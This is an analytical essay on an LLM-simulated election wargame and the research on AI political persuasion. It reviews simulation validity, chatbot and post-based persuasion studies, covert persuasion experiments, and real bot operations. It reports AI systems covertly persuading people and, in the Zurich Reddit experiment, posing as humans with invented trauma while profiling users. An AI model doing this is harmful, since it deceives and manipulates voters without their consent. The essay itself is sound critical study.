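| LLM with demographics | 60.4% |
| LLM with the interview | 69.4% |
| LLM with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

A demographic profile was worth about one percentage point more than giving everybody the same answer. The interview was worth ten.

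Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* reports that these simulations matched people's answers 85% as well as people matched their own. Readers can easily mistake this ratio for the simulations' accuracy. The best simulation in the table has a ratio of 92%.

Matching a population is easier than matching individuals, because individual errors can cancel out. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), the simulated answers to opinion surveys had an average error of about 6%, meaning 6% of answers would have to move to another option to match the real distribution. That is accurate enough for many purposes, but in a two-candidate race it would be an error of six points in vote share, more than three times Kingston's swing. Comparing two runs with the same citizens might cancel much of the error, but only if it is about the same size in both.

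Close elections are particularly hard to simulate. *Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation* (2026) describes a simulation of South Korea's 2024 general election that picked the right winner in 165 of 244 districts. It got every district right in several party strongholds but only 18% right in South Chungcheong, a swing province, which is worse than chance. This difficulty is relevant to Kingston because its organisers designed the whole country to be a swing district.

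### Changes of mind

Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) ran the most relevant test, reported in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*. They asked 391 people in the UK for their opinions on universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs. On each topic, participants read three Reddit comments and then gave their opinion again. Six LLMs played each participant, given that person's profile, starting opinion and the same comments.

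Given the real starting opinions, five of the six models had no significant overall lean. Their predictions for individuals were still wrong by 0.64 to 0.82 points on average, on a five-point scale. The simulated opinions changed more often than the real ones, but by smaller amounts. People usually kept their opinions and occasionally changed them a lot. The models' rankings of how convincing the comments were had almost no relation to the participants' rankings, but people disagreed with one another so much that another person might not have matched them much better.

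When the models had to infer people's starting opinions from their profiles, all six got both the starting and later opinions wrong. Kingston's organisers similarly used AI to generate opinions from fictional backstories. When Pohl and colleagues removed demographics and personality from the profiles given to three models, it made no consistent difference, so 40-part profiles may make citizens more varied without making their changes of mind more realistic.

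Pohl and colleagues tested a single round of reading and responding. They warn that longer simulations risk "simulation drift", because each round starts from the opinions the previous one produced, so errors can build up. This warning may apply to Kingston, which ran for four weeks.

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used data from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly acknowledge any reply that changes it. The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one that had changed the poster's mind and one that hadn't. Eight LLMs played the posters and judged each reply separately. The best, GPT-5.5, was right about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That score is low, even though a perfect one was never possible because some posters may have overlooked good replies.

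The models also differed greatly in how easily they gave way. Their published error rates imply the following totals.

| Model | Replies that changed its mind | Wrong judgements |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 33% | 44% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 46% |

The researchers chose equal numbers of replies that had and had not persuaded the original posters. MiniMax therefore had the right overall rate of persuasion, but it was often persuaded by the wrong replies. An organiser who adjusted Kingston's citizens until the right number changed sides could have the same problem. The total would look realistic, but teams could still win votes with arguments that wouldn't work on people.

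In Kingston, citizens also talk to each other. In *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) studied how opinions change in conversation, with 2,788 Americans in groups of four. Participants privately rated their opinion on a six-point scale, exchanged posts and chatted with each of the others, then rated it again. Opinions within the human groups moved closer together, with the standard deviation falling by 0.10 points. When Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, played the same people, it fell by 0.34. One participant distrusted the mainstream news throughout, but the simulated version wrote of "a change of heart" and finished at the opposite end of the scale.

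Survey experiments give a more favourable picture. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) reviews two large comparisons, one covering 156 experiments in psychology and management and the other 70 in social science. The effects that LLMs predicted correlated with the real ones at roughly 0.85 in one comparison and 0.5 in the other, but were too large in both. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, likewise found that LLMs reproduced the direction of several effects on how accurate people judge information to be, but didn't consistently reproduce their size. LLM voters might therefore be a reasonable guide to which of two messages works better, but not to how many votes either would win.

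### How these failures would bias an election game

Too little variety among voters would make a swing larger. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) cites earlier work by Bisbee and colleagues, who found that simulated survey answers could match a population's averages while varying much less than people's answers. Most of Pohl's models also put too many people in the neutral middle. To see the effect on an election, suppose that each voter's preference is a number, with positive numbers favouring Hawthorne, and that preferences follow a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation *σ*. If posts push everyone slightly towards Hawthorne, by an amount *δ*, then:

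swing ≈ 0.4 × *δ* ÷ *σ*

With *σ* = 1 and *δ* = 0.045, the swing is 1.8 points. Doubling the spread of opinion to *σ* = 2 cuts the swing to 0.9 points, because fewer voters are close enough to the middle to change sides. The organisers set the citizens' initial alignments, but four weeks of conversation could have moved too many of them towards the middle.

Stereotyped partisans would probably have the opposite effect. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found that political views explained about 10% of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60 to 69% when LLMs answered. Many real voters agree with one party on some issues and the other party on others. If Kingston had too few such voters, a post about a single issue would have had fewer votes to win.

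Agreeableness in simulated voters would inflate the effect of almost any campaign, and would particularly help the side that posted more. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026), LLM agents' estimated susceptibility to their group's opinions was over 80%. However, GLM-4.7 was harder to persuade than the Reddit posters, so an organiser can't assume that every LLM is easily swayed.

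A model's own political lean could shift the result without any bots. *General Decision Models* (2026) describes a simulation of the 2024 US presidential election with about 330,000 voters. When the voters had only demographic profiles, every state the simulation got wrong was one it gave to Kamala Harris but Donald Trump had won. The Korean simulation leaned towards conservatives, so researchers have to measure the direction of the lean for each model and country.

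Subtracting one run from another removes a constant lean in the simulated voters, but not a tendency to find one side's arguments more convincing. Suppose Kingston's citizens read equal numbers of bot posts for each candidate but were slightly more receptive to the left-wing ones. The bots would produce a swing to Hawthorne even if both sides' teams were equally good. This is another possible reason the vote moved towards Hawthorne even though Castillo had more active teams.

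LLMs may also weigh evidence differently from people. Chen and colleagues found that LLMs gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. That makes it more likely that CtN_QUT's undecided voters asked for credible data because an LLM was playing them.

Finally, the layout of the instructions and the wording of the questions can affect the results. In the prisoner's dilemma experiments by Ye and colleagues, changing only the layout of a character's description made a large difference to one model and almost none to another. Pohl and colleagues asked half of their participants about a statement in favour of universal basic income and half about its opposite. After people read the comments, their support fell by similar amounts in both groups, 0.43 and 0.36 points. When Gemini 3 Flash simulated the participants, support fell by 0.54 points in the first group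 and 0.05 in the second. Asking Kingston's citizens whether they supported Hawthorne might therefore have produced a different swing from asking whether they supported Castillo.

These problems affect Kingston to the extent that an LLM decided whether citizens changed their minds. If the update function used only numbers, the organisers' probabilities determined how persuadable the citizens were, and the LLMs' biases entered mainly through what citizens and journalists wrote. That would avoid some of the problems, but the organisers would still have to show that their probabilities resembled real people's behaviour.

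### The argument over generative social simulation

Social scientists were arguing about how to validate simulated societies long before LLMs. Larooij and Törnberg think LLMs have probably made the problem worse. The economist Thomas Schelling's simple model of segregation is useful even though it resembles no actual city, because anyone can follow how its rules produce the result. LLM characters are too complicated to explain that way, and their builders have rarely tested them well enough for their behaviour to count as evidence about people. Larooij and Törnberg add in the journal version of their review, *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, that an LLM may reproduce a known social pattern because it has read the research describing it. Kingston is fictional, so no model could have known who would win, but there is also no real result to compare with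 the simulated one.

There is strong evidence that LLMs can sometimes stand in for people. The best comes from Park and colleagues, who measured the distortions in simulations and then reduced them. Basing simulations on interviews and surveys together, rather than on demographic profiles, closed about half of the gap between simulations and people on most of the distortions they measured. For exaggerated experimental effects, the improvement was 46%, with a wide margin of error (27% to 73%). Training a model on other participants' answers helped further. Chuang and colleagues found that training Llama on real conversations reduced its convergence, which had been excessive, from 0.34 to 0.06, slightly below the level among people.

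These results are weaker reasons to trust Kingston, because its citizens aren't modelled on particular people. Park's most accurate simulations were, and those people had supplied hours of information about themselves. Even the improved simulations exaggerated experimental effects, and they were no better than demographic ones at predicting choices in economic games. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) gives a fair warning in its title, since better survey answers don't guarantee better predictions of what a campaign will do.

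Larooij and Törnberg do see a use for these simulations in developing early ideas and trying them out cheaply. Kingston is well suited to this. Researchers could use it to form the hypothesis that attacks in the final week might work better than a month of praise, then test that on people. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* sets a fairly lenient standard for such exploratory work, which should show only that a result doesn't depend on a single prompt, random seed or model. The standard is strictest for claims about policies and interventions. The organisers' claim that small teams can swing an election should meet a standard much closer to the strictest one, and they have published only one rerun.

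### What UNSW could check

Vassar and colleagues don't report comparing Kingston's simulated citizens with real people. The closest they come is a survey question asking players whether they could tell citizens from other teams' bots. Of 69 respondents, 40% thought they could, 27% said they had difficulty and 32% were neutral. The paper's discussion section combines the last two groups and describes 59% as "unable to distinguish" citizens from bots, although the neutral respondents hadn't said that. Nobody tested whether the players who thought they could tell the difference were right. LLMs ran both the citizens and the bots, so confusing them doesn't show that either resembled a person.

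In their journal article, Larooij and Törnberg recommend testing social media simulations on behaviour such as how users respond to what they see. The organisers already have records of what Kingston's simulated citizens saw and how they responded, so they could show some of the same posts to real people and compare the responses.

The organisers could recruit several hundred Australians, give them a short briefing on Kingston and its candidates, and ask them how they would vote and for their views on a few issues. Each participant would then read a feed from the game and answer again. For every participant, they would create a simulated citizen with the same starting answers, show it the same feed and update the citizen using Kingston's actual update function.

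Some participants would need to read a feed with no election posts, because people's answers vary even without persuasion. In Park's study, about a fifth of answers changed over two weeks. Fewer would change within one session, but without this comparison group the organisers could still mistake ordinary inconsistency for persuasion.

The test wouldn't need to be very large. Suppose each feed contains 20 posts supporting the candidate its reader opposes. If each post has a 1 in 100 chance of changing the reader's vote, about 18% of readers will switch at least once. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, about 2% will. Among 400 readers, that is about 73 people compared with 8, a difference that would be easy to see even if some answers were inconsistent. Both rates are invented, but the organisers' code contains the actual rate for Kingston.

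Human readers would have no long-standing loyalty to Hawthorne or Castillo, so they would probably change their minds more easily than they would in an Australian election. That would make it easier for Kingston's simulated citizens to match them. If the simulated citizens still changed their views more than the human readers did, they would almost certainly be too persuadable. If both groups changed by similar amounts, the organisers would have good evidence about the effect of reading posts in one sitting, but not about the effect of four weeks of posts competing with family, work and television. Using invented candidates would also be safer than exposing people to falsehoods about real politicians.

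Several checks require no human readers. The organisers could count how many citizens switched candidates during the month and compare the figure with surveys that interview the same voters repeatedly during a campaign. They could measure whether the spread of opinion shrank between the first day and the last, and whether political alignment predicted the citizens' other opinions better than it does in surveys of Australians. They could also swap the candidates' names and parties in a few thousand bot posts and show both versions to identical citizens. If the versions favouring Hawthorne consistently won more votes, part of the swing might have come from the model's politics.

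## Comparing the swing with persuasion measured in people

Studies of tens of thousands of people have found that AI can change political opinions, sometimes by a lot. But the largest effects come from conversations that people agreed to have, whereas Kingston's bots competed for attention in a feed. Whether bots could produce a swing of 1.78 points among real voters depends on how much of the effect would remain in a feed and how many votes it would change.

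### Conversations with chatbots

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested chatbots on voters in four campaigns: the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland, and a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics. Each participant exchanged three to five rounds of messages with a chatbot arguing for one side. More than 2,000 people took part in the US experiment. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale in about six minutes. Across the campaigns, roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

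That is a large effect for six minutes, but it doesn't mean 3.9% of Trump voters switched. Someone who moves from 10 to 14 on the scale still votes for Trump. Argyle notes in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* that the chatbots moved only people who initially opposed the candidate, and moved Americans least. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, which is one reason Nature Asia (2025) gives for doubting that the effects would carry over to real politics.

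Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test of what makes these chatbots persuasive in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. Across three experiments, 76,977 UK adults talked to one of 19 LLMs about one of 707 political issues, and rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. Conversations lasted about nine minutes and moved opinions by 9.4 points on average. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point. Using many factual claims added far more, but about 30% of the claims made by the most persuasive versions were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

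This gives some support to CtN_QUT's advice about credible data, since people respond to evidence too, at least in conversation.

Newer models have done better still. In 2025, Chen, Kalla and colleagues found two Claude models about as persuasive as campaign videos. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people and elite debaters, including four world champions, and found AI more persuasive. According to Import AI (2026), AI was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

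Conversations can also change what people do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A seven-minute chat raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. Across the 15 chatbot versions in the first experiment, the effect on opinions was almost uncorrelated with the effect on signatures (0.05). Opinions changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. An AI campaign might therefore gain more by getting its supporters to vote than by converting opponents. The wargame couldn't show a gain in turnout because everyone in Kingston voted.

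### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

All of these experiments guaranteed that people received the message. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens without that guarantee. They built a general-purpose chatbot, and 3,160 registered voters from three US states used it for a month before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Everyone else used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them later had a single chat in which an AI openly argued against their view.

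Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open chat moved them by 0.36. On whether the government should pay everyone $1,500 a month, the covert campaign shifted support by 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7) and the open chat by 21 percentage points.

The covert chatbot had a smaller effect partly because it mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people using it never saw a mention. This was so even though, halfway through, the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news and suggested economic topics for conversation. The covert arguments were also weak when people did see them. Among people who received one because of the experiment, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open chat. The covert chatbot's sentences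 about basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat.

Participants noticed something, too. They rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

A short political remark in the middle of something else is closer to a post in a feed than a nine-minute debate is. The comparison is imperfect because people had come to trust this chatbot over a month and it had no rivals arguing against it. Both should have made persuasion easier for it than for a Kingston bot.

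### Posts and bot accounts

An LLM can influence people who only read its messages and never talk to it. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, asked participants to read LLM-written messages on subjects such as a carbon tax and an assault weapons ban. The three experiments had 4,829 participants. According to a summary by the Stanford Department of Sociology, the messages typically moved opinions by 2 to 4 points on a 100-point scale, about as much as messages written by ordinary people.

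In the 707-issue study, Hackenburg and colleagues found larger effects from 200-word messages, of 6.1 and 6.9 points for two OpenAI models. Conversations with the same models added another 2.9 and 3.6 points. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear advantage for interaction, but Hackenburg's later study was much larger and is probably the better guide. In that study, a written message had about two thirds of the effect of a conversation, so moving from a chat to a post loses surprisingly little if people read the post carefully, as survey participants usually do.

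A bot can also change whom people listen to. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), researchers put an LLM bot into an experimental network where people chose whom to follow over three rounds. About 70% followed the bot at least once, and about 38% followed it in every round. Participants also tended to follow other people whose views were closer to the bot's. They had some idea that it was artificial, but this didn't seem to put them off. However, the bot was promoting accurate beliefs, which gave people a good reason to keep listening, and a bot spreading rumours about a maternity ward might not keep its followers so easily.

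Experiments on real platforms have given mixed results. *Opinion dynamics*, a 2025 review, describes one in which bots replied to people who had posted racist tweets, and bots with certain profiles reduced the racism. In another, researchers changed Facebook and Instagram feeds to show fewer like-minded sources, but polarisation didn't fall as predicted. What people post may be easier to change than what they believe.

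None of these experiments tested a false majority, in which dozens of accounts pretend to be independent people who agree. That was a central tactic in Kingston, so the evidence from people lacks the estimate an organiser would most want.

### When an LLM edits the posts

LLMs can also shift a debate by editing what people write. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) gave nine LLMs human-written posts on contested topics and asked them to improve the writing while preserving the meaning. The edits still pushed posts in consistent directions, for example towards gun control and against atheism. The main analysis covered only edits that stayed on the author's side, so the posts changed only in how emphatic they were.

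The researchers then calculated what would happen if people kept reading one another's edited posts. In their model, people form each new opinion partly from their original one, with weight *λ*, and partly from what they read. The LLM keeps a proportion *m* of each opinion and pulls the rest towards its own neutral point. If everyone uses the LLM, is equally stubborn and has balanced influence on others, the final shift in average opinion is the one-off effect of editing multiplied by:

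(1 − *λ*) ÷ [*λ* + (1 − *λ*)(1 − *m*)]

With *λ* = 0.3 and *m* = 0.9, the multiplier is 1.9. It rises to 4.7 if people are less stubborn (*λ* = 0.1). In simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, 60% of whom used the LLM, the shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off effect.

If this is right, experiments that measure one reader at a time could miss most of the eventual effect. But the multiplier comes from simulated opinions, and the study didn't measure whether the edited posts changed real people's minds. The multiplier also relies on steady pressure in one direction, so two campaigns pushing against each other would lose much of that advantage.

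### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

In the experiment closest to a real bot campaign, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on Reddit's ChangeMyView forum between November 2024 and March 2025. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed the 1,532 comments that Reddit later allowed the forum's moderators to release.

For each discussion, the system wrote 16 possible replies, used an LLM judge to pick one in a tournament, and posted the winner after a random delay. In some cases, it had first used the posting history of the person it was answering to guess their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. In about 43% of the comments, the bot claimed an identity or personal experience, including professional authority and personal trauma.

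Some people on ChangeMyView said that the bots had changed their minds. Publicly reported totals ranged from 6 to 12 such acknowledgements, called deltas, per account. The released comments aren't labelled by method, so outsiders can't tell whether profiling people helped. Users there have also invited strangers to argue with them, which few voters do. Because the comments were spread over 1,515 threads, two bots hardly ever appeared in the same discussion, so the experiment can't show what a crowd of bots would do.

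The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told users on 26 April. Reddit's chief legal officer called the project "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts, the preprint was taken down, and the principal investigator received a formal warning. The users hadn't agreed to take part in an experiment, to let a model profile them, or to discuss sensitive subjects with invented trauma survivors.

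The scientific argument for secrecy, that people may behave differently if they know about the bots, is reasonable but doesn't justify what the Zurich team did. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) had one chatbot describe itself as human and another as AI, and found no difference in how much they persuaded people. Velez and colleagues' participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material, but not when or on what subject. A wargame with simulated voters avoids the problem altogether, which is a good reason to run one even if its numbers are less trustworthy.

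### Why the results aren't directly comparable

| What people received | Measure | Immediate effect | A month or more later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-minute chat supporting Harris (likely Trump voters) | Candidate preference, 0 to 100 | 3.9 points | About a third, across all campaigns |
| Nine-minute chat with GPT-4o on a UK issue | Agreement, 0 to 100 | About 9 points | 36% to 42% of it |
| Chat or video about college fees for immigrants | Share in support | 13 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
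| One open chat about basic income | Share in support | 21 percentage points | – |
| Eight weeks of covert arguments about basic income | Share in support | 1 percentage point | – |

Only the last three rows are based on counts of people on each side of a question, as election results are, and they measure support for a policy rather than a candidate. Voters are probably harder to persuade about candidates, because they already know a lot about the candidates and often support a party.

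An effect measured immediately after a chat is relevant on the last day of a campaign, but most of it will have faded if the chat took place a month before the vote. Kingston's organisers counted votes at the end of the campaign, so their swing included any switching back.

The basic-income results also need adjusting because Velez and colleagues always argued against the participant's existing opinion. A campaign for one candidate would waste many of its arguments on people who already support that candidate. In an evenly divided electorate, a 1-point effect among people who hear arguments against their own opinion becomes a swing of about half a point overall.

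### Converting persuasion into a swing

A simple formula puts these differences in order. For each side, multiply the share of voters reached by the net share of those voters whose vote changes, then subtract the opposing side's result:

swing to Hawthorne = (*r*ₕ × *v*ₕ) − (*r*꜀ × *v*꜀)

Here *r* is the share of all voters whom a side's bots reach, and *v* is the share of those voters who switch to its candidate because of the bots and still support that candidate on election day. If Hawthorne's bots reached 60% of voters and converted 5% of them, while Castillo's reached 50% and converted 2.44%, the swing would be 3 − 1.22 = 1.78 points.

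The table shows what Hawthorne's side would need for the same result, first without opposition and then against a campaign that reaches as many voters and wins over 3% of them.

| Voters reached | Must win over, if unopposed | Must win over, if opposed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.8% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 3.6% | 6.6% |
| 25% | 7.1% | 10.1% |
| 10% | 17.8% | 20.8% |

Chatbot conversations have large effects but reach few people. If they had the 5-point effect that remained after a month in the study of college fees, a campaign would need to hold conversations with 36% of the electorate to match the wargame's swing. Chen, Kalla and colleagues tried to recruit people through advertisements on Meta's platforms, offering $1 for a chat. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, at most 73 sent the chatbot two or more messages. Even if every voter saw the advertisement and 0.9% of them chatted, the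 swing would be 0.04 points, or about two votes in Kingston.

Posts reach more people, but converting their effects into votes takes more guesswork. Under the earlier bell-curve approximation, the share of votes changed is about 0.4 times the shift in opinion, measured in standard deviations. For the basic-income experiment, it predicts changes of 14 points for the open chat and 1.4 for the covert campaign. The measured changes were 21 and 1, so the approximation is good enough for a rough estimate.

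Suppose that an LLM-written post moves an attentive reader by 3 points on a 100-point scale, which is the middle of the range for Bai's messages, and that opinions have a standard deviation of 30 points.

| Step | Assumption | Effect left, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Careful reading in a survey | 0.4 × 3 ÷ 30 | 4.0 |
| Ordinary attention | 14% of the survey effect | 0.56 |
| A month before the vote | 40% remains | 0.22 |
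| Limited reach | Half of voters see the post | 0.11 |
| Opposing campaign | Equally persuasive post reaches 40% | 0.02 |

In Kingston, the swing is about four votes without opposition and one with it. The figure for attention comes from Chen, Kalla and colleagues, who asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a survey effect would remain in a real video advertisement that viewers couldn't skip. The median answer was 14%, but answers ranged from 1% to 60%. At 60%, the unopposed swing would be almost half a point. Posts are easier to ignore than these advertisements, so 14% may be too high.

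The calculation covers only one post, but Kingston's teams wrote millions. If every post had the same effect and the effects added up, 16 posts per voter reached would be enough to produce an unopposed swing of 1.78 points. An active social media user could easily see that many in a month. The assumption that the effects of repeated posts add up is therefore more important than any other here.

The best evidence on whether more persuasive conversations persuade people more comes from the basic-income experiment. Velez and colleagues used participants' earlier conversations to predict how often the subject would come up. The third with the highest predictions had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, against 0.78 for the third with the lowest, but they were no more persuaded. Both averages are small, so the result doesn't rule out an effect from a feed with several bot posts every day.

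### Could effects this small decide an election?

Effects this small could change the result if the election were close enough. The covert chatbot's 1-point effect would shrink to roughly half a point in a one-sided campaign. In Kingston that is about 20 votes, which would have been almost enough to beat Castillo in the rerun. Velez and colleagues also say that effects of this size could matter in a close race, though they mainly conclude that covert persuasion does much less than people fear.

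Bot posts are also extremely cheap, and the models writing them are getting more persuasive. A campaign could therefore be worthwhile even if it persuaded only one reader in 100. It can also concentrate on a marginal district or on the final week, when the effects have less time to fade. If people repeat what they read, the effect could spread to voters who never saw the bots' posts.

Both sides can use cheap posts, as well as human volunteers, television and ordinary advertising. Chen, Kalla and colleagues estimated that chatbots would cost $48 to $74 per vote, compared with $100 for video advertisements, but they assumed that advertisements keep only 1% of their survey effect while chatbots keep all of theirs. If advertisements kept 14%, the experts' median, they would cost about $7 per vote, much less than chatbots.

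Opponents can also respond by attacking the source. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT try to correct people's misconceptions about economics, and it was less successful when people saw it as politically biased. Knowing which side a bot supports might therefore protect people, even though the earlier experiments suggest that knowing it is a bot may not help much.

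In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon argues that AI is unlikely to influence election results much in the near future, and worries more about a steady loss of trust in institutions. The human evidence mostly supports the claim about elections. Bots could still decide an occasional very close election, but a net swing of 1.78 points from posts alone, against active opponents, would be surprisingly large. To get that result among people, Hawthorne's teams would have needed much better reach or arguments than Castillo's, or the effects of repeated posts would have to add up in a way that those of the covert chatbot's arguments didn't.

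## Comparing the game with bot campaigns in real elections

People in persuasion experiments read what the researchers give them, but a bot campaign in a real election has to find its own readers. The platform may delete its accounts, and voters also hear about politics from television, friends and the candidates. Most fake accounts seem to fail to find readers. The AI-assisted campaigns that got furthest in 2026 did so mainly by placing stories in the news rather than by flooding social media feeds.

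### Conditions in Kingston and in real elections

| Condition | Kingston | Real elections |
|---|---|---|
| Bot content | About 60% of posts | Unknown, and different for each platform and topic |
| Moderation | Not part of the contest | Platforms remove accounts, sometimes in very large numbers |
| Account checks | The organisers gave each team up to 41 accounts | Operators have to create, buy or steal accounts |
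| Loyalties | A starting preference between two fictional candidates | Often years of support for one party |
| News | Two sites, whose reporters searched the platform for stories | Many outlets, some of which check rumours |
| Corrections | No electoral commission or fact-checker among the special characters | Officials and journalists debunk some claims |

Nearly all of these differences helped the bots, and so did the scale of the game. If the 42 scoring teams used all their accounts, Kingston had 43 campaign accounts for every 100 voters. Australia has about 18 million enrolled voters, so matching that ratio there would take nearly 8 million accounts. A bot farm that X (formerly Twitter) removed in August 2026 had about 200,000 accounts, on a platform with users all over the world.

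Kingston's full turnout is less of a problem for comparisons with Australia, where voting is compulsory, than for comparisons with the United States.

Unlike the students, real operators can also spend years on a campaign, hire staff and pay influencers whom people already follow.

### How much online content comes from bots

The competition's website cites a figure of 51% from the security company Imperva. This is the share of web traffic that comes from bots, so it doesn't support the claim, which people sometimes make, that AI produces about half of all online content. A bot that checks the price of a flight a thousand times a day creates a lot of traffic but no content, and an LLM-written article that someone posts by hand adds almost no bot traffic. The figure also doesn't measure how much of what people read comes from AI, let alone how much of it is political.

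Cyabra, a company that sells disinformation detection, provides a more relevant estimate. According to UTS (2025), it found that roughly one in five accounts it analysed on X in discussions of the 2025 Australian election were fake and used AI-generated images. This estimate should be treated with caution because Cyabra has a commercial reason to find a large problem. A fake account also isn't necessarily a bot, because a person can run one by hand.

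A detector's mistakes can inflate such an estimate. Suppose that 10% of accounts are fake, and that a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 12% of the genuine ones. It will label about 20% of all accounts as fake, though more than half of those are genuine. Without published error rates, outsiders can't tell whether an estimate of "one in five" means that 20% of accounts are really fake, or 10%, or some other share.

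Vassar and colleagues write in their introduction that nearly one in five accounts in some election discussions are bots, and in their abstract that bots generate nearly one in five posts during global events. The share of accounts and the share of posts can differ a lot. In Kingston, the teams had at most 30% of the combined voter and team accounts but wrote 60% of the posts.

Neither measure shows how often people see posts by bots. A bot network can write a fifth of the posts on a subject and have almost no readers if nobody follows its accounts.

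### What researchers found in real operations

The best-known study of exposure and voting covers the 2016 US presidential election, which took place years before campaigns could use modern LLMs. Eady and colleagues (2023) surveyed the same Americans more than once and linked their answers to the accounts they followed on Twitter. 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to accounts run by Russia's Internet Research Agency. In the last month of the campaign, the average participant could have seen about four posts a day from Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

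Exposure was heaviest among people who identified strongly as Republicans, most of whom were likely to vote for Donald Trump anyway. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. Their sample of about 1,500 people was too small to rule out an effect of a few tenths of a percentage point, which could matter in a very close state. But the study is much better evidence about real voters than Kingston is, and it does not support the idea of a large swing.

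Later networks had similar trouble finding an audience. *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* (DiResta, 2026) describes six that targeted the 2022 US midterm elections. Twitter had connected three to China and three to Iran. Of their 705,864 tweets, 592,333 (84%) got no likes. Kingston's teams wrote ten times as many posts for an electorate of 4,000.

A few of the tweets found an audience, and the most successful had 31,303 engagements. An average would be misleading, since one popular post can matter more than thousands that nobody sees. But Americans still dominated the conversations that the networks were trying to enter. DiResta, who helped analyse the networks, warns against treating evidence of effort as evidence of impact.

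#### Changing the conversation

The Russian operation Storm-1516 relies less on volume. Its operators invent a story, plant it online and use influencers to introduce it to people inclined to believe it. Some of those people then repeat it without knowing where it came from. Researchers call this "narrative laundering".

Storm-1516 spread the false stories about Zelenskyy that the Clemson team tracked in *State-sponsored agenda setting*, a 2026 paper in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. In the interview published by Jackson and Hendrix, two of the researchers said they followed 11 stories over about a year and a half. One was that Zelenskyy's wife had bought a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewellery. Hardly anyone had mentioned Cartier in connection with Zelenskyy before, so the researchers could see how the share of posts on X containing both words changed when the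 story appeared.

An average of 7.5% of posts about Zelenskyy contained words from the new story in the first week, falling to 1% in the second. The share of posts linking him with corruption rose from 10% to about 17% in the week that a story spread.

Most of that increase probably consists of posts about the false stories themselves. If all of those posts counted as being about corruption, and the remaining 92.5% mentioned it as often as before, the total would be:

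7.5 + (0.925 × 10) = 16.75%

The researchers found almost exactly this, which suggests that the stories took over part of the conversation for a week without prompting much extra discussion of other accusations.

That share is still a considerable achievement for an operation spreading invented stories. Darren Linvill, one of the researchers, said any marketing company would celebrate it. He also argued that politicians may respond to what they think the public believes, so an operation could affect policy without persuading many people.

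However, these figures are an imperfect measure of success. A post calling the Cartier story a lie contains the word "Cartier", so the count includes people debunking it. The 11 stories were well documented and may have attracted more attention than the operation's average story. The researchers didn't set out to measure votes, so their results don't contradict those of Eady and colleagues or show that the Russians changed an election.

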